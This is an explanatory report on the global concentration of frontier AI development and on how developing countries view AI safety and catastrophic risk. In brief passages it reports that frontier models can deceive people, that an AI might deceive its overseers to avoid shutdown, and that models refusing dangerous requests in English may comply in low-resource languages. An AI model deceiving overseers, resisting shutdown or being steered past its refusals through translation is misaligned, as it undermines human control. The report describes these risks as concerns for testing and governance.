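# Where frontier AI is built, and how countries that lag behind see its risks

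## Where frontier AI is built and what it means to lag behind

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, translate, program and answer questions across many fields, unlike older systems that did one job, such as reading X-rays or spotting card fraud. The companies that train frontier models are called frontier labs, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most frontier labs are American, a smaller number are Chinese, and the rest of the world largely uses their models.

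This geography affects who earns money from AI and who could cut others off from it. It also affects the debate about danger, because much of the research on how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe is done in or close to the frontier labs. Governments far away may see the danger differently, or see it as somebody else's doing. How far behind a country is depends a good deal on how the gap is measured.

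### Some terms

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm from AI. It can come from misuse, as when someone uses a model to design a weapon or attack a power grid. It can also come from loss of control, when an AI system acts against the intentions of the people running it and they cannot stop it. In the narrow sense, AI safety means preventing harm on that scale. Many people use the term more broadly to mean preventing any serious harm from AI, including discrimination, fraud and bad medical advice. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for dangerous capabilities.

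Model risk comes from what a model can do, while deployment risk comes from where it is used, by whom and under what institutions. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes a case of deployment risk involving a tool with no dangerous abilities. Google Health built the tool to screen photographs of the eye for a complication of diabetes. In Thai clinics it rejected more than 20% of the nurses' images because the lighting there did not match the lighting in its training data. The nurses fell back on patients' written histories and sent home those who seemed unlikely to have the condition.

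Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Training produces a model's weights, the numerical values that encode what it has learned. Developers of open-weight models publish these values, so anyone with suitable machines can download, run and modify the models. If a model is closed, or proprietary, the company keeps the weights and customers use the model over the internet on the company's terms.

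A country lags if its own developers have no model at the frontier. Nearly every country does, and the lag can be measured in months, compute or money. The Global South is the usual name for the developing countries. UN Trade and Development defines these as Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia without Israel, Japan and South Korea, and Oceania without Australia and New Zealand. This definition includes China and Singapore, though many authors leave them out. A middle power is a country other than the United States and China with enough wealth, industry or diplomatic weight to affect international outcomes, such as France, India or South Korea. These categories overlap. France lags but is not in the Global South, India is both in the Global South and a middle power, and China is in the Global South by the UN's definition while its companies compete with the American labs.

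Dependence here means relying on AI that a foreign company or government can withdraw, reprice or alter, and that has no ready substitute. AI sovereignty means a country's ability to run, and if necessary build, the AI it relies on without foreign permission.

### Counting models

Most published counts of AI models are based on one database, a list of "notable" models kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. A model qualifies if it was state of the art at release, has more than 1,000 citations or a million monthly users, or was of similar historical importance. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, takes its country figures from this list. In 2025 the United States released 50 notable models, China 30 and South Korea 5. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom released one each. A few companies released most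 of these models. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, and LG released four of South Korea's five.

The web summary of the same chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), gives different counts, with 59 American models and 35 Chinese ones. This is probably because Epoch keeps adding models to its list, including old ones. The ratio is about five to three either way, but the additions make comparisons across years riskier. On the updated data, Stanford HAI found that releases fell from 2024 to 2025 in every major region. The Next Web (2026) reported that China's output had doubled from 15 models the year before, but it seems to have compared the new edition's count with the old edition's.

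A stricter count is more lopsided. The World Bank calls a model "frontier" if it ranked among the ten models with the most training compute to date when it was released. Using Epoch's data from May 2026, it credits the United States with 50% of all models and 71.3% of frontier models. China has 24% of all models but only 4.7% of frontier models, level with Canada and behind the United Kingdom at 7%. Czechia has 1.6% of frontier models, the same as South Korea. These shares don't fit the industry of 2026 well, probably because the count includes every model that was ever in the top ten, even those from years when a modest budget was enough.

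Epoch's staff pick the notable models by hand, so the list is not exhaustive. Stanford HAI credits a model to a country if at least one author works at an institution there, which means some models count for more than one country. The World Bank's frontier measure has a more serious problem because it ranks models by training compute and misses laboratories that get good results with less, as several Chinese companies do. American companies have stopped publishing their training compute, so the figures for the largest models are outside estimates.

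Two sources give a figure of about 87% for the share of notable AI models that come from different groups of countries. Sharma, in *87% of AI Models Come From Two Countries*, wrote that nearly 87% originate in the United States and China. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) attributes 87% to high-income countries, which hold 17% of the world's population.

The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) assigns more than 900 notable AI models, dating from the 1950s to June 2025, to the country of each model's lead contributor. The United States has 62%, other high-income countries 25% and China 13%. India has two models and Argentina one. High-income countries, including the United States, therefore account for 87%. That figure excludes China, which the World Bank classed as upper-middle-income. The United States and China together account for 75%. allAfrica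 was among the outlets that reported the 87% figure correctly.

In 2025, the two countries released 80 of the 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's data, or about 84%, though some models may be counted twice. The two-country claim is therefore roughly right about last year but wrong about the history of the field. That error matters because it leaves out a quarter of all notable models, which came from the countries between the top two and everybody else: Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Many of them are middle powers that once did more at the frontier than they do now.

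### Compute, data centres and chips

Stanford HAI estimates that by the end of 2025 the world's AI chips had as much computing power as about 17.1 million H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit. This capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Nvidia designed the chips that provide over 60% of it, Google and Amazon designed much of the rest, and the Chinese company Huawei accounts for a small but growing share. Analysts infer these totals from company revenues and financial disclosures. They sort the chips by designer, so the figures don't show which country the chips are in.

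Counts of data centres show little beyond location. The United States has 5,427, Germany 529, the United Kingdom 523 and China 449. Stanford HAI warns that the count ignores size, computing capacity and use. A small server building counts as much as a vast AI campus, so Germany's higher count does not show that it has more capacity than China. The ranking is also uncertain, since the World Bank, using a different source, places China second in the world.

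A University of Oxford report counted the world's large AI computing hubs by the nationality of the company that runs them. According to GZERO Media's summary, American companies run 87 hubs, around two-thirds of the total, Chinese companies run 39 and European companies run six. Nine companies hold about 70% of the market. The operator's nationality matters because a foreign company may control a data centre on a country's soil. There is less evidence about the countries with the least computing capacity. *How emerging economies are changing the AI race* (2026), an opinion article in The National, puts the Global South's share of high-performance computing at under 3%, excluding China and India, but names no source. The order of magnitude is plausible, but the unsourced figure is weak evidence.

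Advanced chips are the most concentrated part of the industry, and different countries lead in making them. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost every leading AI chip, including those designed by Nvidia and its rival AMD. To print the finest circuits, a chipmaker needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds and which cost $220 million or more each. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, dominate the memory that sits beside the processor, and the American firm Micron is the other large supplier. So the United States, which leads on nearly every other measure, depends on factories in Taiwan, though TSMC began production at an American site in 2025.

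Different countries lead in supplying the raw materials. China produces 99% of the world's gallium, which is used in high-performance semiconductors, and the Democratic Republic of Congo mines 52% of the world's tantalum, which is used in capacitors. A country can gain bargaining power from its place in the chip supply chain even if it has no AI of its own.

### Money and people

The gap is widest in private investment. American AI companies drew $285.9 billion in 2025 and Chinese ones $12.4 billion, a ratio of 23 to 1, according to The Next Web's report on the AI Index. California alone received $218 billion. The United States also leads in cumulative venture funding for AI start-ups up to July 2025, with 73% of the total in the World Bank's 2025 data. Other high-income countries received 18%, China 8%, and all other developing countries combined less than 2%.

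These figures exclude public money. The omission makes little difference for the United States, where federal AI contracts and grants totalled about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, according to the policy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). It matters more for China, where the state coordinates and supports much of the industry, so the ratio of 23 to 1 overstates the gap by an unknown amount. The figures also exclude what large companies spend on their own data centres. The World Bank cites projections that five American firms (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) will together make capital investments of more than $750 billion in 2026, a sum larger than Argentina's economy.

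AI researchers are spread more widely across countries than money is. Of some 658,000 people whom the data company Zeki ranks as top AI authors and inventors, 220,520 worked in the United States in 2025, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. Switzerland and Singapore have the most per head, with about 110 for every 100,000 inhabitants. The data cannot show which country leads the world because they exclude China, which publishes more AI papers than any other country and produced 41 of the 100 most-cited ones in 2024.

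It is more useful for tracking movement. Between 2011 and 2024, the United States had an average net gain of 197 of these people a month, while India, which trains researchers on a large scale, had a net loss of 200. The American gain fell from 324.6 a month in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) adds that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has dropped 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year.

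### Why the concentration persists

The World Bank explains the concentration as a loop that starts when a company uses its capital to buy compute. Hardware costs for the leading AI supercomputers have grown 1.9-fold a year, and Colossus, the supercomputer of Elon Musk's xAI, had required more than $7 billion in hardware by June 2025. The cost alone excludes nearly all companies and most governments.

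Compute then attracts researchers. Someone who wants to study very large models has to work where such models exist, and universities can rarely afford them. According to the World Bank's 2025 report, academics were the lead contributors to 51% of notable models before 2022 and about 20% since then. In 2025 only one notable model came from academia alone. Researchers who cluster in one place also pass on tricks of training that nobody writes down. They attract venture capital and start-ups, which attract more researchers. The San Francisco Bay Area is the standard example.

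Good researchers with enough compute produce better models, which attract users. Those users bring in revenue, which spreads the cost of training over more customers, and data, which help improve the next model. Investors who see both then fund a larger round of compute, which researchers use to build better models again.

An outsider with money may still struggle to get chips, because TSMC and ASML can serve only so many customers. Building its own chip factories is also hard for a country, because productivity in chipmaking rises with experience. Newcomers start with higher costs and need years of production to bring them down. Governments can also deliberately restrict access. Since 2022, the United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it has revised the rules several times.

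This loop is less tight than the diagram suggests. According to the World Bank's own 2025 report, chatbots do not necessarily have network effects. A chatbot works as well for its first user as for its millionth, whereas a social network is worthless without one's friends on it. Each extra user also requires more computing time from the provider, so size brings smaller savings than it did for earlier software. The top-ranked model has changed several times since early 2025. The fall in migration to the United States also weakens the link between compute and researchers, at least for that country.

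China has models close to the top despite having a small fraction of America's private investment and restricted access to the best chips. Its own head start came from a huge pool of engineers, a large home market, established technology companies and state support. India has some of these advantages too, and two notable models. The loop explains well why few countries reach the frontier, but much less well which of those countries leads.

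### Building AI and using it

The measures so far concern building AI. The World Bank separates innovation (creating new models or methods) from adaptation (customising existing ones, for instance by further training an open-weight model on a local language) and adoption (using a product as it is). A country can use AI products widely without creating any new models or methods.

ChatGPT had reached 209 of 218 economies by March 2024. In April 2025, more than 40% of its traffic came from middle-income countries, with Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam among the heaviest users, and less than 1% came from low-income countries. The sharp divide in use is between the poorest countries and everyone else, whereas in the model counts it is between two countries and the rest. The traffic figures cover visits to one product and are grouped by national income, so they cannot show how Africa compares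 with Latin America.

The evidence on businesses is less clear. In the 2025 report, deliberate adoption by firms was only 8% in advanced economies and lower in developing ones. A year later, the World Bank found that adoption rates among firms in developing countries had surged to match the American rate. Yet the same report finds that developing countries still lag in adopting AI, with wider gaps for more complex uses and between small and large firms. Both findings can be true if many firms have tried a chatbot but few have rebuilt any of their work around AI.

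AI use spreads faster than AI development because somebody else has already paid the fixed cost of building the model. With a model at the level of the first ChatGPT, processing a million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) cost about $20 in late 2022 and $0.07 two years later. That drop in price is the main reason the World Bank advises most developing countries to adapt existing models instead of building their own. But cheap access does not guarantee a good product. ChatGPT recognises only 10 to 20% of sentences in Hausa, which 94 million people speak in Nigeria.

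### China, France, India and Kenya on the same scales

Set side by side, the figures make "lagging" look like several conditions under one name.

| Measure | United States | China | France | India | Kenya | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | 1 | not listed | not listed | Stanford HAI |
| Notable models from the 1950s to June 2025, by lead contributor | 62% | 13% | within the 25% of other high-income countries | 2 models | none | World Bank |
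| Data centres, 2025 | 5,427 | 449 | 322 | 153 | outside the top 15 | Stanford HAI |
| Top AI researchers gained or lost per month, 2011–24 | +197 | not covered | −12 | −200 | not shown | World Bank |
| Share of AI start-up funding to July 2025 | 73% | 8% | within the 18% of other high-income countries | within the last 2% | within the last 2% | World Bank |

China lags behind the United States in frontier AI but leads nearly every other country. France is close to China in data centres but far behind it in models. Unlike most rich countries, though, France has a company, Mistral AI, that trains its own models and publishes some of them. India has very few models in the counts, yet its developers are more active in AI projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, than those of any advanced economy in the World Bank's sample except the United States. India's strengths are in adapting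 existing AI and in its skilled people, who often go on to work abroad.

Kenya's column is mostly empty. These indexes are designed to compare leaders, and they capture little about a country with no notable models and few data centres. Kenya may be ahead of its neighbours or behind them, but none of these measures would show the difference. The same is largely true for most of Africa, where many countries have no data in the count of data centres. France and Kenya are both "countries without the frontier" by definition, but grouping them together gives little indication of what either could do next.

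### The lag in months

A lag in months is the time between a leading model reaching some level of ability and a trailing model reaching the same level. It is often much shorter than the gaps in money and compute suggest. In February 2025 DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company, briefly matched the best American model. Stanford HAI reported that Anthropic's top model led the best Chinese model by 2.7% in March 2026. Yet China has about a fifteenth as many frontier models as America, when "frontier" is defined by compute, and draws a twenty-third as much private investment. A writer can therefore make China look close or far behind by choosing which measure to cite.

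The lag of open-weight models matters more for countries with no lab of their own, because those are the models they can run without permission. Epoch AI put that lag at about four months in May 2026. The figure combines many skills, so a model that trails by four months overall may trail by more or less on a particular one. Catastrophic risk depends on particular skills, above all help with cyberattacks or weapons.

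Because the lag is this short, a Kenyan ministry or a French hospital with the right hardware can download a model about as good as the best one of a few months earlier, and so can a criminal group anywhere. How far a country lags in building AI is therefore a poor guide to how exposed it is to the harms. The lag could grow if companies stop giving away models that cost a great deal to train, and the open share of newly released notable models has already fallen from 56% in 2020 to about 40% in 2025. Meta, for years the most prominent American publisher of open-weight models, kept its newest model, Muse Spark, closed. Even a free model needs chips, which most countries have to buy under other governments' export controls or rent from a foreign cloud company.

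## The claim that AI safety discourse is centred in Western frontier labs

The harms of frontier AI can reach any country with an internet connection, but most of the people who study catastrophic harms work in a few rich countries. Critics often go further and say AI safety discourse is centred in Western frontier labs. Some mean that the researchers and their funders are mostly American and British. Others mean that researchers worry about the wrong harms, or about too few of them. Still others mean that only a few companies and governments can examine the most capable models, so everyone else has to rely on what they say about the dangers.

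One of these claims can be true without the other. A researcher in Nairobi may work on the same risks as a colleague in San Francisco, so the field can spread to new places without taking up new subjects. It can also take up new subjects while the work stays in the same place, as when a company in San Francisco tests its chatbot for bias in Swahili.

### People and money

Few people work on AI safety in the narrow sense. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of CeSIA, a think tank that campaigns on catastrophic risk, cites an earlier tally of about 500 people in 45 organisations on the non-technical side of the field. By comparison, the UN's climate body has admitted 3,907 non-governmental organisations as observers, though that number includes industry groups.

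The 500 is a worldwide total. The essay also cites an estimate of about 258 full-time posts in AI governance in the United States alone, with 3.6 researchers for every advocate. If the two figures cover the same kind of work, about half of the field's policy staff are in the United States, though the comparison is rough because one figure counts people and the other counts full-time posts. Both leave out technical researchers, many of whom work inside the labs, so a full count would probably be even more concentrated. The five research organisations that the essay names as typical employers in the field (Apollo, Redwood, METR, RAND and GovAI) are all American or British.

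"Western" is too broad a word for this pattern. The essay offers a guess that perhaps five people in France meet policymakers and journalists about these risks. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, made a similar point about AI as a whole when he said that its global north is "two countries and a few companies". Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records the event where he spoke, the launch of a research network in New Delhi in February 2026.

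Chinasa Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, lists several AI safety groups outside the West. The ILINA Program in Kenya runs seminars and fellowships for early-career African researchers. AI Safety Cape Town does research and holds workshops, AI Safety Asia trains civil servants, and impactRIO in Brazil and AI Safety Colombia run courses. Singapore has issued 25 AI governance initiatives, and the Singapore Consensus, a government-backed statement of research priorities in AI safety, is named after it. Chinese researchers have their own safety field. The list shows that people outside the West work on AI safety, but it doesn't include how many people these groups employ or what they spend. Okolo also reports that African researchers contribute less than 0.05% of publications at AI conferences. That figure covers AI research in general, and it suggests that an African safety field would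 have few researchers to recruit from.

The sources of funding are harder to trace than the people involved. The network launched in New Delhi has founders from India, Brazil and other countries of the Global South, but the commitments at its launch included infrastructure investment from Microsoft. Travel is a smaller obstacle. Geetha Raju of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras could not get a visa in time for a UN session on AI safety in Geneva in July 2026, so a colleague had to read her statement.

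Governments take part in the field through AI safety institutes. Britain and the United States created theirs first, and Japan, Canada and South Korea announced plans to follow. In autumn 2024 the United States announced an international network of institutes that also included Australia, France and the European Union, according to Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*. Kenya is also a member, and Thigo called it the only one from the Global South. His count leaves out Singapore, a member that the UN classes as a developing country. India opened its own institute in January 2025 but, if Thigo is right, had not joined the network a year later. Nearly all the members are rich countries, and most are allies of the United States.

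### Which harms count as safety

Okolo wrote her list to introduce a series on what she calls the Global Majority, which largely overlaps with the Global South. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, planned the series for February 2025. She argues that the dominant discourse reflects a Western way of thinking and favours abstract future scenarios over harms that marginalised communities already face. She includes marginalised groups in rich countries, such as Black, Indigenous and disabled people, so her complaint is only partly about geography.

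Six contributors wrote on five regions, and Okolo's outline of their essays shows that their aims differed. Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon proposed that Southeast Asia take a larger part in existing safety work, with tests of models in local languages and more trained staff. Grace Chege of ILINA asked what openly available models mean for technical safety research in Africa. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, writing on Oceania, challenged the debate itself, which in his view puts growth and control above sustainability and sovereignty. A safety institute could satisfy Ee and Kraprayoon by hiring people and translating its tests, but those steps would hardly address Kereopa-Yorke's objection.

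Liz Orembo, a Kenyan policy researcher, argues in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026) that international efforts measure model risk and largely miss deployment risk. Safety institutes test whether a model can help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack, deceive its testers or act on its own. Orembo accepts that these are serious concerns, but her examples of deployment risk are a credit-scoring system that shuts informal workers out of finance, a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot refuse, a welfare system with no appeal, and a medical translation tool that fails in a language nobody tested. A model could pass every frontier safety test and still do harm in all four settings.

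She adds that the usual remedies rely on a country's institutions. A transparency report protects people if a journalist reads it, a regulator follows it up and a court can order a remedy, but it may change nothing where those institutions are weak.

One objection is that this asks safety institutes to do other bodies' work. Rich countries already have data protection authorities, courts and consumer agencies to deal with unfair credit scores, but very few bodies can test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. A small team of specialists may do the most good by sticking to those tests. Orembo's argument is strongest where the other bodies don't exist or have no staff. But what those places lack may be a working regulator, and calling the problem "AI safety" won't create one. The label still matters, because summits, research money and access to models have been organised around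 it.

The two sorts of risk also overlap more often than Orembo's contrast suggests. In 2022 a ransomware attack hit more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica and cost the country about 2.4% of its annual GDP, according to *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025). A model that makes such attacks easier is a model risk, which labs test for, but the damage an attack does depends on the defences of the country it hits.

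When researchers in the Global South choose their own projects, they tend to choose the ones Orembo would recommend. The network launched in New Delhi, which goes by both Global South AI Safety Research Network and Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, announced five for its first year:

- tests of how well models perform in many languages
- a classification of harms related to gender
- guidance for governments that buy AI
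- better methods of evaluation, with a first study on labour markets
- an assessment of AI tools in health information systems

None of these is about weapons or loss of control. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation explained at the launch how language alone can be a safety problem. In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so a health chatbot could miss the emergency.

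### The safety session in Geneva

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The General Assembly had created it to give every member state a place in discussions that a small group of countries had dominated. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, quotes a co-chair's figures of more than 4,000 people and 170 countries.

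The organisers framed the safety session around interoperability, meaning how different national rules can work together. In Orembo's account, this let the delegates avoid the question of what safety is. Scientists warned that frontier models had shown that they could deceive people. A middle group of countries asked for common standards. Most governments from the Global South talked about power and capacity. A Pakistani delegate said that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards, and a South African delegate demanded frameworks that fit the realities of developing countries.

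The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, a speech-recognition transcript of the session, broadly supports Orembo's summary, but the blocs are less distinct in it. South Africa's delegate sounds milder than in the summary, praising existing frameworks for setting a shared baseline, asking for "better coordinated, adaptive, and inclusive governance" and raising the use of AI in defence. Brazil asked for regulatory freedom but also for independent audits and final human control over decisions. Latvia, a member of the European Union, complained that leading models serve its language's two million speakers badly and that the gap with bigger languages is growing. Sam Gregory, who heads the human rights group WITNESS, based in New York, warned against turning to catastrophic risk whenever "safety" is mentioned. He wanted attention for deepfakes and the doubt they spread about real events.

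The disagreement over which harms count therefore exists within Western countries as well as between them and the rest of the world. A Latvian official and a Kenyan researcher can have the same complaint about language, and a New York campaigner can share Okolo's view of speculative risks.

### What 1,534 submissions say about priorities

The UN invited written submissions before its Global Dialogue on AI Governance and received more than 1,500. They are the nearest thing to a worldwide sample of what organisations want from AI governance. More than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent the largest share, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to the UN announcement reported in IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and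 inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026).

If most groups put safety first, one might expect many of them to write about catastrophe. CeSIA's staff collected the submissions and searched them for particular words, and *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports the results for 1,534 documents.

| Term | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "cyber" | 518 | 34% |
| biorisk | 32 | 2% |
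| "superintelligence" | 15 | 1% |
| "artificial general intelligence" | 15 | 1% |
| "takeover" | 1 | 0.1% |

The author acknowledges that he has an interest in low numbers. He runs an organisation that lobbies policymakers about catastrophic risk, and he cites the count as evidence that the field needs more lobbying. His interest is a reason to look closely at the method, but not to reject the figures, which anyone can check against the published submissions.

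The search matched exact strings of letters, so "cyber" matched cyberbullying and cyberspace as well as cybersecurity and cybercrime. As a count of people worried about AI-assisted attacks, 518 is therefore too high. The count for "takeover" is too low, because an organisation can fear that people will lose control of AI without using that word. A search for English terms will also miss much of what people wrote in Spanish or French.

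A reader of the essay tested this by having Claude, Anthropic's AI model, check every submission for concern about loss of control or similar dangers. Claude found such concern in 108 submissions, or 7%. In one, the African Union warned that an AI system might deceive its overseers to avoid being shut down. Another came from South Korea's AI safety institute. The author replied that loss of control is a broader idea than human extinction. With the help of another Claude model, he reviewed 64 submissions that his own software had tagged as discussing AI with goals of its own, and found about nine that mentioned extinction, disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence.

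The count is one, nine or 108 of the 1,534 documents, depending on the question. The highest figure is still only 7%, and it relies on a language model's reading of the documents, which nobody seems to have checked against a human one. But it is far higher than one document, and the difference matters when people quote the lowest figure as proof that the world does not care.

Organisations may also leave risks unmentioned for tactical reasons. The author describes a joint submission from about ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed a public call for "red lines", or absolute limits on what AI may do. Its drafters named no specific risk because they feared that officials who disagreed would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign the submission. More than 200 submissions mention red lines, but a word search cannot show which of the writers had catastrophe in mind.

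The published totals also aren't divided by region, so they don't show whether Africans use the vocabulary of the frontier labs and the groups around them less than Europeans do. They do show that this vocabulary is rare in a large international consultation, which fits the idea of a small, inward-looking community. The better evidence is that most groups put safety first but hardly any of them wrote about superintelligence, so most must have been using "safety" in the wide sense.

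The Dialogue's official outcome is similar. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw agreement on four matters, which did not include catastrophic risk: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights with special attention to children, and the need for cooperation.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Official interest in catastrophic risk was much greater in 2023. The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November and focused it on the dangers of frontier models. The Seoul summit of May 2024 kept that focus. Governments set out goals for cooperation on risk in the declarations from both summits. Okolo reports criticism of how the organisers chose participants, and she finds it unclear whether the declarations improved equality between countries.

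The Paris summit of February 2025 was mainly about investment. The United States and Britain refused to sign its closing statement, which Kraus describes as a text on AI ethics. US Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety". Two months later, African governments and companies met in Kigali. Wiaterek and her co-authors describe the resulting Africa Declaration on AI as more optimistic about technology, with a strong emphasis on development and comparatively little on systemic risk.

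The Kigali summit complicates both sides of the argument. It supports the view that catastrophic risk is not an African priority, but Wiaterek and colleagues' description of it gives no sign that African governments focused on deployment risk instead. They asked for growth, much as governments in the UN consultation asked for capacity. Orembo and Okolo speak for researchers and civil society, and their governments may not share their priorities.

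The New Delhi summit of February 2026 came closer to what they want. Leading AI companies made the New Delhi Frontier AI commitments, under which they are to share data on how people use their models and develop tests of performance in many languages. Both concern what happens after release. Abhishek Singh of India's national AI programme called the commitments a huge achievement, though they have no legal force. The American policy writer Dean Ball got the impression in New Delhi that talk of very powerful AI was considered impolite in global policy circles, where people saw "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as an American imperialist idea. This is only one visitor's impression, relayed by CeSIA's head in his essay, but it would help to explain why "artificial general intelligence" appears in only 15 submissions.

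Kraus argues that the West itself lost interest in AI safety. In 2023 the G7 produced a code of conduct that advised developers to test for biological threats and for models that copy themselves. The G7's 2025 AI statement does not contain the word "safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kraus considers Donald Trump's return to office a major cause, but not the only one. France, Germany and Italy had already opposed binding European rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, when the French company Mistral was lobbying for lighter treatment.

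This is a good reply to anyone who treats "the West" as a single actor pressing its fears on other countries, but a weaker reply to the complaint about subject matter. When Britain renamed its institute, the institute kept its work on security but said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, the subjects closest to Okolo's concerns. When governments retreat, the labs and the small organisations near them also account for a larger share of whatever discussion of catastrophe remains.

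Since Kraus wrote in August 2025, governments have partly returned to catastrophic risk, mostly as a matter of national security. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an order Trump signed in June 2026 that creates a voluntary scheme for the government to see powerful models before release. The G7's most prominent AI topic that month was the safety of children. According to CeSIA's head, G7 ministers included cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in their declaration but left out loss of control.

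### Who can test the models

To find out whether a new model could help someone build a weapon, testers need access to it, preferably before its public release, and few get access that early. The American centre signed agreements for early testing with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Trump's order lets developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, but it expressly rules out compulsory licensing, and Tanner and colleagues point out that it does not directly mention testing. Even the governments with the best access see unreleased models only because companies agree to show them. A government with no such agreement has to rely on what those testers and the companies choose to publish.

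Costa Rica's science minister, who co-chaired the Geneva session, traced this to hardware. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has about 15%. She argued that "concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence" because whoever has the machines has more say over which risks people measure, which tests they accept and which languages they include.

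The standard tests support her point. Okolo points to MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge that is a poor measure of performance outside Western languages, and to TruthfulQA and SuperGLUE, which rely on knowledge of American law, politics and culture. Researchers have since written tests in several African languages, Arabic, Indonesian, Quechua and Haitian Creole. Testing in more languages should matter even to people who care only about catastrophic risks. The minister told the session that models often behave less safely in languages with little digital text. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but complies in a rarer language, anyone with a translation tool can get around the refusal.

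Defenders of the present arrangement say safety researchers gather near the labs because that is where they can have an effect. There they can examine models that are unavailable elsewhere, talk to the people who trained them and persuade a company to change its plans. CeSIA's head makes a related case for lobbying the labs' employees, because chief executives have extraordinary access to heads of state and staff can influence what the executives say. Neither argument depends on prejudice about whose problems matter.

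The explanation works well for closed models and the dangers that come from their abilities, but badly for deployment risks, which are easier to see in a clinic or a benefits office. Urvashi Aneja, whose Digital Futures Lab helped to found the Global South network, argues that organisations close to real users notice risks that no laboratory test will show. The explanation also doesn't cover open-weight models, because a tester in Nairobi is kept from examining those by a lack of money, chips and trained staff.

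Kenya has started with a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out new AI products under the communications regulator's supervision. Orembo says Kenya still lacks the technical capacity to test imported frontier systems. She doubts that all 54 African countries could ever build their own institutes, and proposes a single one under the African Union. That institute could begin with open-weight models and products already on sale in Africa, but it would still need a company's consent to see a closed model before release.

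## Catastrophic risk as a problem made by others: the view from developing countries

A government that cannot test frontier models may decide that testing them is not its job. Officials and researchers in developing countries have given several reasons for thinking so, and the reasons fit together as an argument:

1. We do not build these systems.
2. Those who create a risk should bear the cost of preventing it.
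3. Our urgent harms are different ones.
4. Safety rules written elsewhere may slow our development.
5. Therefore catastrophic risk is not ours to pay for.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction that combines claims from different people. They usually hold only one or two of these claims, and several reject the conclusion.

### Who holds the premises

Developing countries other than China build very little frontier AI. A senior state attorney at Rwanda's justice ministry wrote in an opinion article for the Rwandan newspaper The New Times that "a small group of corporations and countries" develops and shapes AI.

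But governments do decide where to use these systems. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy calls for faster adoption in public services. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) cites both as signs of how quickly AI is spreading on the continent. A health ministry that joins such a programme helps decide who will depend on a model it did not build.

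The premise about cost is a moral one. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, comes close to it. The paper describes mass deaths as bad anywhere but "particularly unjust" in the Global South if the cause is a technology that rich countries developed and mainly benefit from. This is a judgement about who is wronged, and the paper does not say who should pay for prevention or how much.

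A Nigerian practitioner who works with the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, says that talk of existential risk (human extinction or a permanent collapse) "lands poorly" in conversations with Nigerian officials. It sounds abstract and Western to them, like "someone else's problem". They respond at once to the fear that Nigerian workers and data will produce value that flows to San Francisco while Nigeria gets the disruption.

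This is one person's account of private conversations, but others describe something similar. In the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Interview with Sundeep Waslekar* (2026), whose contents seem to date from mid-2025, the head of the think tank Strategic Foresight Group says that Global South countries want access to the technology and worry about fraud and crime, but "do not want to discuss" the catastrophic risks that leading AI scientists warn about. He overstates the case, since the African Union warned the UN about AI that deceives its overseers. The Rwandan attorney gives priority to the exclusion people already face, such as when a West African family cannot borrow for a funeral because a credit model trained on Western habits treats the expense as irresponsible.

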